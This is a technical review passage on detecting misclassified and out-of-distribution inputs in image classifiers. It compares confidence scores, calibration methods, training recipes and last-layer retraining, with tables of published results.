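Suppose the top logit exceeds the other two by 2 and 2 for input A, and by 1.2 and 12.2 for input B. At T = 1, MSP depends mostly on the smallest gap, which is smaller for B, so A scores higher. As T rises, MSP depends more on the average gap, which is much larger for B, so B eventually scores higher. A two-class problem has only one gap per input, so temperature cannot change how MSP ranks inputs.

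ODIN, a detection method, deliberately uses this effect. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) found that raising the temperature improves detection until further increases make no difference. Familiar images tend to have a larger average gap, which raises their MSP, but their gaps are also more uneven, which lowers it. A large T removes the effect of the unevenness. It also makes the probabilities useless as measures of confidence. At T = 1,000, inputs A and B have MSPs of .334 and .335, barely above the .333 of a pure guess. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) likewise notes that calibration aims to match the true chance of being right on familiar data, while ODIN aims to separate familiar from novel data as widely as possible.

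Temperatures fitted for calibration are usually much closer to 1, so they change the ranking only a little. In *Mitigating Overconfidence*, whose experiments include tables of patient records, temperature scaling raised the AUROC of MSP for novelty detection by at most 1%. Fei Zhu and colleagues measured its effect on misclassification detection in three networks on each CIFAR dataset. AUROC fell by 0.2 to 1.8 points in all six cases when T was fitted on validation images, and rose by less than 0.3 points when T was fitted on the test images. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found that temperature scaling did not necessarily improve ranking and calibration in the same ImageNet models. Because scaling can reorder inputs, *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026) reports selective classification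 results with and without it.

### Calibration error across 56 recipes

Temperature scaling does not change the network's weights. A different training recipe changes the features and logits, so it can change calibration and detection much more. Krumpl and colleagues report the expected calibration error (ECE) and the mean AUROC over 21 detectors for each of their 56 ImageNet networks.

Of the 55 other recipes, 34 have a lower ECE than the original, but 32 of those 34 also have a lower mean AUROC. The other two, AugMix and AutoAugment, are better on both measures. The remaining 21 recipes are worse on both.

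| Recipe | Accuracy (%) | ECE (%) | Mean AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 3.6 | 89.1 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 1.9 | 89.7 |
| PixMix, 90 epochs | 77.4 | 1.5 | 88.1 |
| Mild adversarial training | 73.8 | 1.2 | 87.3 |
| Noise from image generators | 67.3 | 1.8 | 84.2 |
| SwAV (self-supervised) | 75.3 | 2.5 | 84.1 |
| D (timm library) | 80.0 | 3.0 | 83.5 |
| C1 (timm library) | 79.8 | 22.1 | 83.1 |
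| Frozen random filters | 74.9 | 2.9 | 79.8 |
| v2 (torchvision library) | 80.9 | 41.3 | 74.3 |

Half of the 32 recipes lose at most one point of AUROC, which could be noise, since there is only one network per recipe. Eight lose more than three points. The best-calibrated network, the mild adversarial one in the table, is 1.8 points below the original. The timm recipes D and C1 have almost the same accuracy and AUROC, although C1's calibration error is seven times D's.

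Networks with a very high ECE are still worse at spotting novel inputs. All 18 networks with an ECE above 5% have a mean AUROC at least two points below the original. This group includes mixup, CutMix and the v2 recipe, which soften the training targets and harm detection in ways that do not depend on calibration, so these methods may cause both the high ECE and the worse detection.

Krumpl and colleagues report a rank correlation of −.17 between ECE and AUROC over every combination of network, detector and category of novelty. The correlation is −.33 among adversarially trained networks and close to zero in the other groups. They conclude that neither accuracy nor calibration reliably predicts detection performance. As with accuracy, the result for all detectors together is a poor guide to MSP alone.

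### Right, wrong and novel

A misclassified familiar input should score low in misclassification detection but high in novelty detection, so Krumpl and colleagues measured three AUROCs for each detector and averaged each over the 56 networks. The table shows these averages for MSP, KNN and GRAM. GRAM scores an input by comparing its activation patterns throughout the network with those of the training images.

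| Score | Right familiar vs misclassified familiar | Right familiar vs novel | Misclassified familiar vs novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.75 | 90.72 | 67.70 |
| KNN | 63.15 | 89.13 | 83.96 |
| GRAM | 50.03 | 89.67 | 89.66 |

All three scores separate novel inputs from correctly classified ones about equally well. MSP is good at finding errors, but it often ranks a misclassified familiar image below a novel one. GRAM cannot find errors, and it recognises a familiar image equally well whether or not the network classifies it correctly. KNN falls between the two.

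Fei Zhu and colleagues show why no single rule is best for both tasks. If rejecting an input costs c and accepting a wrong answer costs 1, the best rule for misclassification accepts an input x when

maxₖ P(class k | x) ≥ 1 − c

The best rule for novelty, if a share π of all inputs is familiar, accepts x when

p(x | familiar) / p(x | novel) > (1 − π) / π

For example, take two equally common classes whose inputs are normally distributed on a line with standard deviation 1, centred at −2 and 2. An input at 0 has a 50% chance of belonging to either class, so the misclassification rule rejects it for any c below one half. If an input at 8 belongs to either class, it almost certainly belongs to the right-hand one, so the same rule accepts it. But an input that far out is about 66 million times less likely than one at the centre of that class, so the novelty rule rejects it unless novel inputs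 are just as rare there. MSP approximates the misclassification rule, so it can detect novel inputs between the classes but not ones far beyond them.

Despite this difference, networks that do well at one task often do well at the other if both tasks use MSP. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared many pretrained networks. Those that were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones also tended to be better at detecting novel classes, with a rank correlation of .4 to .5. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, this correlation rose to .54–.77, while the correlation between accuracy and detection fell from .6–.73 to .34–.43. As with the earlier accuracy correlations, differences in architecture could produce part of this relationship.

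### Methods that improve one task and harm another

Calibration and novelty detection can conflict when a method is designed to improve one of them. Fei Zhu and colleagues trained three kinds of network on each CIFAR dataset, with three runs per setting, and measured misclassification detection. Label smoothing, mixup and focal loss all improved calibration. Averaged over the three networks, plain training with MSP gave an AUROC of 92.1% on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing cut it to 82.6% and mixup to 89.0%, while focal loss made almost no difference. The drops were smaller on CIFAR-100, at most 1.6 points. Focal loss reduced the ECE of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100 from 15.0% to 5.7%, but its AUROC stayed within 0.3 points of the baseline.

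They attribute the harm to these methods lowering confidence on all examples, including easy ones, which erases information about how hard each example is. This agrees with Xia and colleagues' results on selective classification with smoothed networks.

Novelty detection methods had similar side effects. The table gives AUROC, in percent, averaged over the three networks. The novelty columns are also averaged over six datasets, nearly all far from the training classes. The table has no CIFAR-100 novelty result for outlier exposure.

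| Method | CIFAR-10, errors | CIFAR-10, novelty | CIFAR-100, errors | CIFAR-100, novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training, MSP | 92.1 | 91.2 | 86.5 | 76.3 |
| Plain training, MLS | 88.4 | 92.6 | 80.8 | 78.9 |
| Plain training, energy | 88.1 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| LogitNorm | 89.5 | 96.0 | 80.0 | 83.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 91.5 | 98.3 | 84.8 | – |

Every alternative to plain training with maximum softmax probability (MSP) is better at detecting novel inputs but worse at detecting errors. Switching from MSP to the maximum logit score (MLS) lowers error detection by 4 to 6 points and raises novelty detection by 1 to 3 points, with no change to the network. ResNets trained on ImageNet also became worse at detecting errors.

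*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes the general claim, first made in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), and argues that suitable calibration can help to find errors in some tasks. Zhu and colleagues' own remedy shows that calibration and error detection can improve together. It looks for "flat minima", settings of the weights where small changes barely affect the loss, because a right answer with a wide margin over its rivals should stay right after such changes. To find them, the method trains against the worst small disturbance of the weights and averages the weights from late in training.

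The flat-minima method improved calibration, error detection and novelty detection on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-100 results are the most direct evidence on whether a better-calibrated model can be worse at novelty detection. Each cell compares plain training with the flat-minima method, in percent.

| Network | ECE | AUROC, errors (MSP) | AUROC, novelty (MSP) | AUROC, novelty (energy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
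| ResNet-110 | 15.0 → 2.3 | 84.9 → 87.4 | 74.2 → 72.9 | 76.4 → 80.2 |
| Wide ResNet | 7.1 → 5.8 | 88.5 → 89.9 | 78.0 → 81.5 | 79.9 → 88.5 |
| DenseNet | 8.0 → 2.1 | 86.2 → 87.8 | 76.8 → 71.3 | 80.9 → 79.8 |

The ResNet-110 and the DenseNet became much better calibrated and better at detecting their own errors, but worse at detecting novel images with MSP. The ResNet-110 also gained 2.3 points of accuracy. With the energy score, the ResNet-110 improved at novelty detection, while the DenseNet was still slightly worse. The Wide ResNet, whose calibration improved least, improved most at novelty detection.

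### OpenMix

In *OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), the same group of researchers tried to improve both kinds of detection with images from outside the training classes. They found that outlier exposure does not help to find errors because it lowers confidence on familiar images that the network classifies correctly and packs the features of each class more tightly. Both effects make misclassified images harder to tell from correct ones.

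OpenMix makes two changes. It adds a "reject" class to the network's K classes, and it blends each outlier x̃ with a familiar image x of class y, in the manner of mixup:

x̆ = λ · x + (1 − λ) · x̃

target for x̆ = λ on class y, 1 − λ on the reject class

The training loss is the cross-entropy on ordinary images plus a weighted cross-entropy on the blends. At test time, the network ignores the reject class and uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP) over the original K classes. The blends lie closer to the familiar data than raw outliers do, so they better represent images the network is likely to get wrong.

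Adding a reject class and blending in outliers worked better together than either did alone. For a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting errors was 90.1% with plain training, 91.2% with only the reject class, and 92.1% with both changes. Blending alone, with the outlier's share of the target spread over the known classes, lowered it to 87.1%.

Averaged over the three networks on CIFAR-10, OpenMix raised the AUROC from 92.1% to 93.5% for detecting errors and from 91.2% to 95.0% for detecting novel inputs. It also made the networks slightly more accurate. Outlier exposure was still better at detecting novel inputs, at 98.3%. OpenMix needs outliers, and the experiments used 300,000 random images without any CIFAR classes. Gaussian noise also helped, though less than real images.

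### Abstaining on both kinds of input

Many systems need to abstain whenever the answer is likely to be wrong, whether because the input is novel or because the network has misclassified a familiar one. For such a system, the useful AUROC compares right answers with everything else. If m is the share of misclassified inputs among those it should reject, then

AUROC = m · AUROC(right vs misclassified) + (1 − m) · AUROC(right vs novel)

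Suppose a network with 80% accuracy receives 100 inputs, ten of them novel. It should accept the 72 it classifies correctly and reject the 18 it misclassifies and the 10 novel ones. With Krumpl and colleagues' averages, the combined AUROC for this task is 86.9% for MSP, 72.4% for KNN and 64.2% for GRAM. MSP leads whatever the proportion of misclassified to novel inputs, because it has the highest average AUROC for separating correctly classified inputs from each group. Its low AUROC between misclassified and novel inputs doesn't matter here, since the system should reject both. These are averages over many training recipes, and for a particular network another score may detect novel inputs better.

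The threshold also matters. A system that should abstain on its errors can set the threshold to accept 95% of its correct answers on validation data, rather than 95% of all familiar inputs.

A system needs more than one score if it must respond differently to errors on known classes and to novel inputs, for example by asking a person to choose among the known classes in the first case and to add a new class in the second. It could use MSP to detect errors and a feature-based score to detect novelty, and reject an input if either score is too low. If each threshold accepts 95% of correctly classified inputs, the two together accept at least 90% of them.

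## Which scores withstand a change of recipe, and can the damage be repaired?

Scores computed from the features or the softmax probabilities lose little when a modern recipe replaces an older one, but several scores that depend on logit size fall close to chance. Retraining only the network's last layer can undo much of this damage, though far novelty usually remains harder to detect than under the older recipe. All the results below come from image classifiers.

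### One change of recipe, eight scores

MLS loses about ten points of AUROC when ResNet-50 uses torchvision's v2 weights instead of v1. Some scores lose almost nothing, and others lose three times as much as MLS. The table shows the AUROCs Xiong and colleagues report for two networks, in percent, averaged over near and far novelty.

| Score | Computed from | ResNet-50, v1 → v2 | RegNet, v1 → v2 |
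|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | features | 80.6 → 79.9 | – |
| GEN | softmax probabilities | 83.3 → 82.5 | 85.1 → 84.2 |
| MSP | softmax probabilities | 80.6 → 77.0 | – |
| MLS | logits | 83.0 → 72.8 | 83.4 → 75.3 |
| NNGuide | features and logits | 86.7 → 65.8 | 87.1 → 42.8 |
| ViM | features and logits | 82.4 → 57.0 | 83.1 → 71.5 |
| ASH | logits, after pruning the features | 84.0 → 53.5 | – |
| Energy | logits | 82.7 → 52.9 | 82.9 → 68.7 |

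NNGuide multiplies an image's energy score by its similarity to the nearest training images, weighted by those images' energy scores. ASH removes the weaker activations from the feature vector, rescales the rest and computes energy. On the v1 ResNet-50, NNGuide has the highest AUROC of the eight scores, and KNN and MSP have the lowest. On the v2 ResNet-50, KNN's AUROC is 14 points higher than NNGuide's. On the v2 RegNet, NNGuide does worse than random guessing.

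Energy and MLS are almost equal on the v1 ResNet-50 but 20 points apart on v2. The identity that links them to MSP suggests why. Rearranged, it reads

energy = MLS − log MSP

Energy equals MLS minus log MSP, so the two scores are nearly equal when a network is almost certain of an image. The v2 ResNet-50 is 81% accurate with a calibration error of 41%, so its average confidence on familiar images is only about 40%. The log MSP term is then substantial, and it raises energy most for images with a low MSP, many of which are novel. Suppose a familiar image has an MLS of 6 and an MSP of .40, and a novel one has an MLS of 5 and an MSP of .10. Their energy scores are 6.9 and 7.3, so energy rates the novel image as more familiar, although MLS and MSP both rate it as less familiar. Xiong and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with their results for ASH and NNGuide, which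 both use energy and also fall much further than MLS.

### The fit between recipe and detector

Krumpl and colleagues measured this dependence on a larger scale. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, beyond what was explained by each network's average performance across detectors and each detector's average performance across networks.

Repeating the analysis without near novelty raised the pairing's share to about a third and cut the novelty category's share from 34% to about 7%. Near novelty is difficult for every detector, so the pairing can make less difference there.

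They also ranked the 21 detectors on each network and averaged the ranks. SCALE came first with a mean rank of 5.2, where 11 would be average. GRAM (6.5), NNGuide, ASH and fDBD were also near the top, while MSP ranked low.

This ranking is a poor guide for someone with a v2 checkpoint, because only ten of the 56 networks follow the improved recipes from model libraries. A detector can rank first overall and still fail on those ten. SCALE, ASH and ReAct performed at or near their best on the network trained with the original recipe, and Krumpl and colleagues conclude that these detectors are specialised to it. ReAct clips unusually high activations, which works because novel images produce more erratic activations than familiar ones in conventionally trained networks. Mixup, CutMix and the v2 recipe change that pattern. ReAct's FPR95 with iNaturalist photographs as the novel inputs was 17%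 for the original recipe, 40% for mixup, 59% for CutMix and 89% for v2.

GRAM and fDBD were steadier. Their AUROC across all the networks averaged about two points below its value on the original network. KLM, which compares an image's softmax output with the typical output for each class, showed no decline among the most accurate networks but still ranked low overall.

In the check on four vision transformers, KNN, GRAM and RMDS (a distance score that corrects for how far an image lies from the training data as a whole) held up better than detectors that reshape activations. Xiong and colleagues' results show the same order for torchvision's ViT-B/16 transformer, for which their tables include only v2 weights. The average AUROC was 82% for KNN, 80% for MSP, 76% for MLS, 71% for energy and 65% for ASH.

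### Does label smoothing help KNN?

Bahri and colleagues found that label smoothing improved a nearest-neighbour score. To get the score, they measured the distance in each layer from an input's activations to those of the nearest training example, divided it by the typical distance for familiar data, and averaged the results over the layers. They trained a three-layer network on images of handwritten digits or clothing, and LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on house numbers, CIFAR-10 or faces.

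A smoothing strength of 0.1 raised the AUROC in 26 of the 31 pairings of familiar and novel data. When the network was trained on house numbers and CIFAR-10 was the novel data, the AUROC rose from 72% to 86%.

Bahri and colleagues start from an observation by Müller, Kornblith and Hinton that label smoothing pulls the features of each class together. They assume that smoothing contracts familiar inputs towards a point inside the familiar region, and moves novel inputs towards the edge of that region by a smaller proportion. Under these assumptions, they prove that the ratio of a novel input's neighbour distance to a familiar input's increases. For example, if the novel input's distance shrinks from 3 to 2.4 and the familiar input's from 1 to 0.5, the ratio rises from 3 to 4.8.

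This is the reverse of Xiong and colleagues' argument about logits. In both, smoothing shrinks a quantity more for familiar inputs than for novel ones. That hurts detection when the quantity is a logit, which should be large for familiar inputs, and helps when it is a distance, which should be small. Both proofs assume this unequal shrinkage, so measurements are needed to show that it occurs.

The experiments give limited support for KNN on larger networks. Ten of the 31 pairings use mirrored or upside-down copies of the familiar images as the novel data. The CIFAR-10 network was also so weak that its distance score had an AUROC of 38% against house numbers, with or without smoothing. On networks the size of a ResNet-18, smoothing does KNN little harm, but there is no sign that it helps. Xiong and colleagues tested ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and found that smoothing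 lowered KNN's AUROC by 0.2 to 1.3 points in five of six comparisons and raised it by 0.2 points in the other.

Other parts of a modern recipe can help KNN. On CIFAR-10, the full v2 recipe raised KNN's AUROC from 90.6% to 93.3% on near novelty and from 93.0% to 96.7% on far novelty, while MLS stayed about the same.

### Retraining the last layer

Label smoothing and mixup affect the logits more than the features, so Xiong and colleagues propose replacing only the layer that turns features into logits. They call the method AugDelete:

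1. Run the training images through the network once, without the augmentations, and store the feature vectors.
2. Retrain the last layer on the stored features with plain cross-entropy, for 15 epochs with a learning rate that starts at 0.01.
3. Compute the logits, and the score, with the new last layer.

The rest of the network stays fixed. A tenth of the training images gave most of the improvement, and 20–30% gave all of it. The table shows AUROC and FPR95 for ResNet-50, in percent, averaged over near and far novelty.

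| Score | AUROC: v1 | v2 | v2 with AugDelete | FPR95: v1 | v2 | v2 with AugDelete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 83.0 | 72.8 | 83.1 | 53.0 | 84.8 | 63.1 |
| ASH | 84.0 | 53.5 | 81.7 | 49.6 | 90.6 | 65.1 |
| NNGuide | 86.7 | 65.8 | 77.5 | 44.8 | 72.1 | 58.2 |
| KNN | 80.6 | 79.9 | 79.9 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 55.1 |

AugDelete lowered accuracy by 0.6 points to 80.3%, still four points above v1. The AUROC of MLS returned to its v1 level, but its FPR95 remained ten points higher. Compared with v1, the repaired network had a higher AUROC on near novelty (78.7% against 76.5%) and a lower one on far novelty (87.5% against 89.6%). Its FPR95 on far novelty was 56%, against 38% for v1, so a system set to accept 95% of familiar images would also accept many more far-novel images than it would with v1.

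With AugDelete, NNGuide, the best score on v1, recovered only about half of what it had lost. KNN didn't change, because AugDelete leaves the features alone. The gain from AugDelete is also much smaller when compared with switching scores. GEN had an AUROC of 82.5% on the unrepaired v2 network, less than a point below MLS on the repaired one, and requires no training.

AugDelete raised the AUROC of MLS on all eight torchvision networks that Xiong and colleagues tested. They had v1 weights for five of these, all convolutional, and each repaired v2 network was worse than v1 at detecting far novelty, with AUROC up to five points lower and FPR95 10 to 30 points higher. AugDelete lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points, except in MobileNetV2, where accuracy fell by two points and ended below that of the v1 weights.

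On the ViT-B/16 transformer, AugDelete raised the AUROC of MLS from 68% to 80% on near novelty and from 84% to 92% on far novelty, and the average AUROC of ASH from 65% to 86%. Krumpl and colleagues suggest that many detectors do poorly on transformers because researchers developed them on convolutional networks. The gains from AugDelete suggest that much of the weakness, at least in this transformer, came from how its last layer was trained.

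AugDelete also worked on a ResNet-50 trained with the timm library's A1 recipe. It raised energy's AUROC from 81.8% to 89.6% and GEN's from 84.1% to 89.6%, both higher than the AUROC of any score on the v1 network.

### What the last layer cannot repair

On ImageNet-200, retraining the last layer of a v1 network left MLS's AUROC the same on near novelty and slightly lower on far novelty, so retraining alone doesn't explain the gains elsewhere. For a network trained with the v1 recipe plus label smoothing, AugDelete recovered 1.1 of the 2.2 AUROC points lost on near novelty but only 0.6 of the 3.9 lost on far novelty. Some of the harm from smoothing must therefore be in the features, even though smoothing barely affects KNN.

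One possible reason is that label smoothing shortens the feature vectors. Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and the v2 recipe do this, and Vaze and colleagues found that feature length is itself a good sign of familiarity. KNN, as usually implemented, scales every feature vector to the same length, so it would not be affected, but a new last layer would still have to work with the shortened features. This explanation is a conjecture, because neither group measured feature length under label smoothing alone.

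Xiong and colleagues also tried retraining the whole network for 15 epochs without the augmentations. On ResNet-50, this gave an FPR95 of 45% on far novelty, compared with 56% from retraining only the last layer. On Swin-T, a transformer, it gave worse detection and lower accuracy than AugDelete.

### Revising the recipe

AugRevise, the other repair that Xiong and colleagues propose, changes the recipe for training a network from scratch. It keeps random erasing and TrivialAugment, drops label smoothing, and trains on ordinary and blended images together, as RegMixup does. It also adds a separation loss that makes blended images score lower than ordinary ones. Let E be the energy score of an ordinary image, Ẽ that of a blended image, and m the larger of the two mixing shares, λ and 1 − λ. Then

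P = exp(Ẽ) / (exp(E) + exp(Ẽ))

t = m / (m + 1)

separation loss = −(1 − t) · log(1 − P) − t · log P

The loss is lowest when P equals t, which happens when

E − Ẽ = log(1/m)

The target gap grows as the blend becomes more even, from .11 for a blend of 90% and 10% to .69 for an even blend, where m is .5. The formula fixes the ratio between the exponentials of the two images' energy scores at 1/m, so the target gap in energy is never more than .69. Xiong and colleagues instead describe the loss as fixing the ratio between the images' largest logits.

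After training, AugRevise retrains the last layer with AugDelete. The table gives results in percent on ImageNet-200, with MLS as the score. All networks trained for 100 epochs.

| Recipe | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 46.9 |
| v2 | 86.7 | 82.8 | 62.5 |
| v2 with AugDelete | 86.7 | 85.6 | 51.9 |
| AugRevise | 87.7 | 87.9 | 41.7 |
| AugRevise with label smoothing | 87.3 | 87.2 | 43.9 |

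AugRevise raised AUROC by 0.9 points over v1 and cut FPR95 by five points. Adding label smoothing back removed most of the AUROC gain. LogitNorm with MSP had almost the same AUROC on this dataset, 87.9%, but its accuracy was 1.6 points lower. The separation loss also made AUROC less sensitive to mixing strength. RegMixup matched v1 only with its strongest mixing, while mixup with the separation loss beat v1's average AUROC at all three strengths tested.

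Some of AugRevise's gains come from TrivialAugment rather than the new separation loss. On CIFAR-10, AugRevise raised the AUROC of MLS from 87.5% to 92.8% on near novelty and from 91.1% to 95.3% on far novelty, but adding TrivialAugment alone to the v1 recipe gave 92.2% and 95.3%. On ImageNet-200, TrivialAugment alone did not help, so the separation loss is a more likely source of the gain there.

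On full ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch with AugRevise for 100 epochs had an average AUROC of 84.8% and an accuracy of 77.7%. Fine-tuning the v2 network with AugRevise for ten epochs gave 84.6% and 79.9%. Xiong and colleagues prefer training from scratch, which gave a lower FPR95 on far novelty (36% versus 42%). With an existing v2 checkpoint, fine-tuning gives about two points more accuracy and takes a tenth of the epochs.

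### Normalising the logits at test time

Test-time logit normalisation requires no training at all. Xia and colleagues took it from work by Cattelan and Silva and applied it to networks trained with label smoothing. It subtracts the mean from the logits, divides them by their length and uses the largest result as the score:

score = maxₖ (zₖ − z̄) / (Σⱼ |zⱼ − z̄|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here z̄ is the mean logit, and p sets how length is measured, with p = 2 giving the ordinary length. A search on validation data determines p.

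Dividing by the length of the logit vector greatly improved misclassification detection in the smoothed networks and made little difference in the plain ones. Smoothing suppresses logits unequally, so a misclassified image tends to have a higher largest logit than a correctly classified image with the same MSP. For the MSPs to match, the misclassified image must also have stronger rival logits, which make the vector longer and the divisor larger.

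For example, suppose a network with a thousand classes gives one image a top logit of 10, and another a top logit of 12 and a rival logit of 8.76, with all other logits zero. Both images have an MSP of .957. With p = 2, their normalised scores are 1.00 and .81, so the image with the strong rival now ranks lower. In a plain network, the largest logit is about the same for right and wrong predictions with equal MSP, so there is no difference for normalisation to correct.

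Xia and colleagues proved that when all the logits are positive, adding a positive constant to each of them lowers the normalised score. Subtracting the mean would cancel such a constant, so the proof doesn't strictly cover their method. They argue that the proof still describes what happens in practice, because a few large positive logits dominate the score.

Their main experiments test only misclassification detection, and they recommend studying other kinds of rejection in future work. The benefit may not carry over to novel inputs, because normalisation lowers the scores of familiar images that the network misclassifies, which a novelty detector should accept. It also removes the length of the logits, which gives MLS its advantage over MSP on plain networks. Normalisation would lose less in a network like the v2 ResNet-50, where the length of the logits is a poor signal and MLS does worse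 than MSP. Only a test with novel images could show whether normalisation helps a given network detect them.

### What to check in an inherited checkpoint

Someone who inherits a checkpoint should first check its training recipe for label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, though some papers don't mention smoothing. If the recipe is unavailable, an average confidence far below the accuracy on familiar validation images, as in the v2 ResNet-50, suggests that the model was trained on softened targets. A small gap doesn't guarantee good novelty detection, since timm's D recipe is well calibrated but detects novelty poorly.

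Comparing MSP and energy on a sample of novel images is a more direct test. If energy does much worse than MSP, softened targets have probably damaged the logits. Energy's AUROC was two points higher than MSP's on the v1 ResNet-50 but 24 points lower on the v2 version, and it was also lower on both v2 transformers, Swin-T and ViT-B/16.

The novel images used for testing should resemble those the system will meet. Evaluations should report near and far novelty separately, and should include FPR95 along with AUROC, because the repaired ResNet-50 matched v1 on average AUROC but accepted many more novel images at the same threshold.

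The scores worth comparing depend on what comes with the checkpoint. MSP, GEN and MLS need only the network. KNN and GRAM also need the training images, and AugDelete needs both the images and their labels. For networks trained with heavy regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and RMDS. GEN is also worth including, because its performance declined very little in their study and it had a higher AUROC than KNN on the v2 ResNet-50.

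Detectors with adjustable settings need tuning on the new network, because researchers usually chose the defaults on conventionally trained networks. Retraining the last layer changes the scale of the logits, so the developer must set the acceptance threshold again using familiar images.
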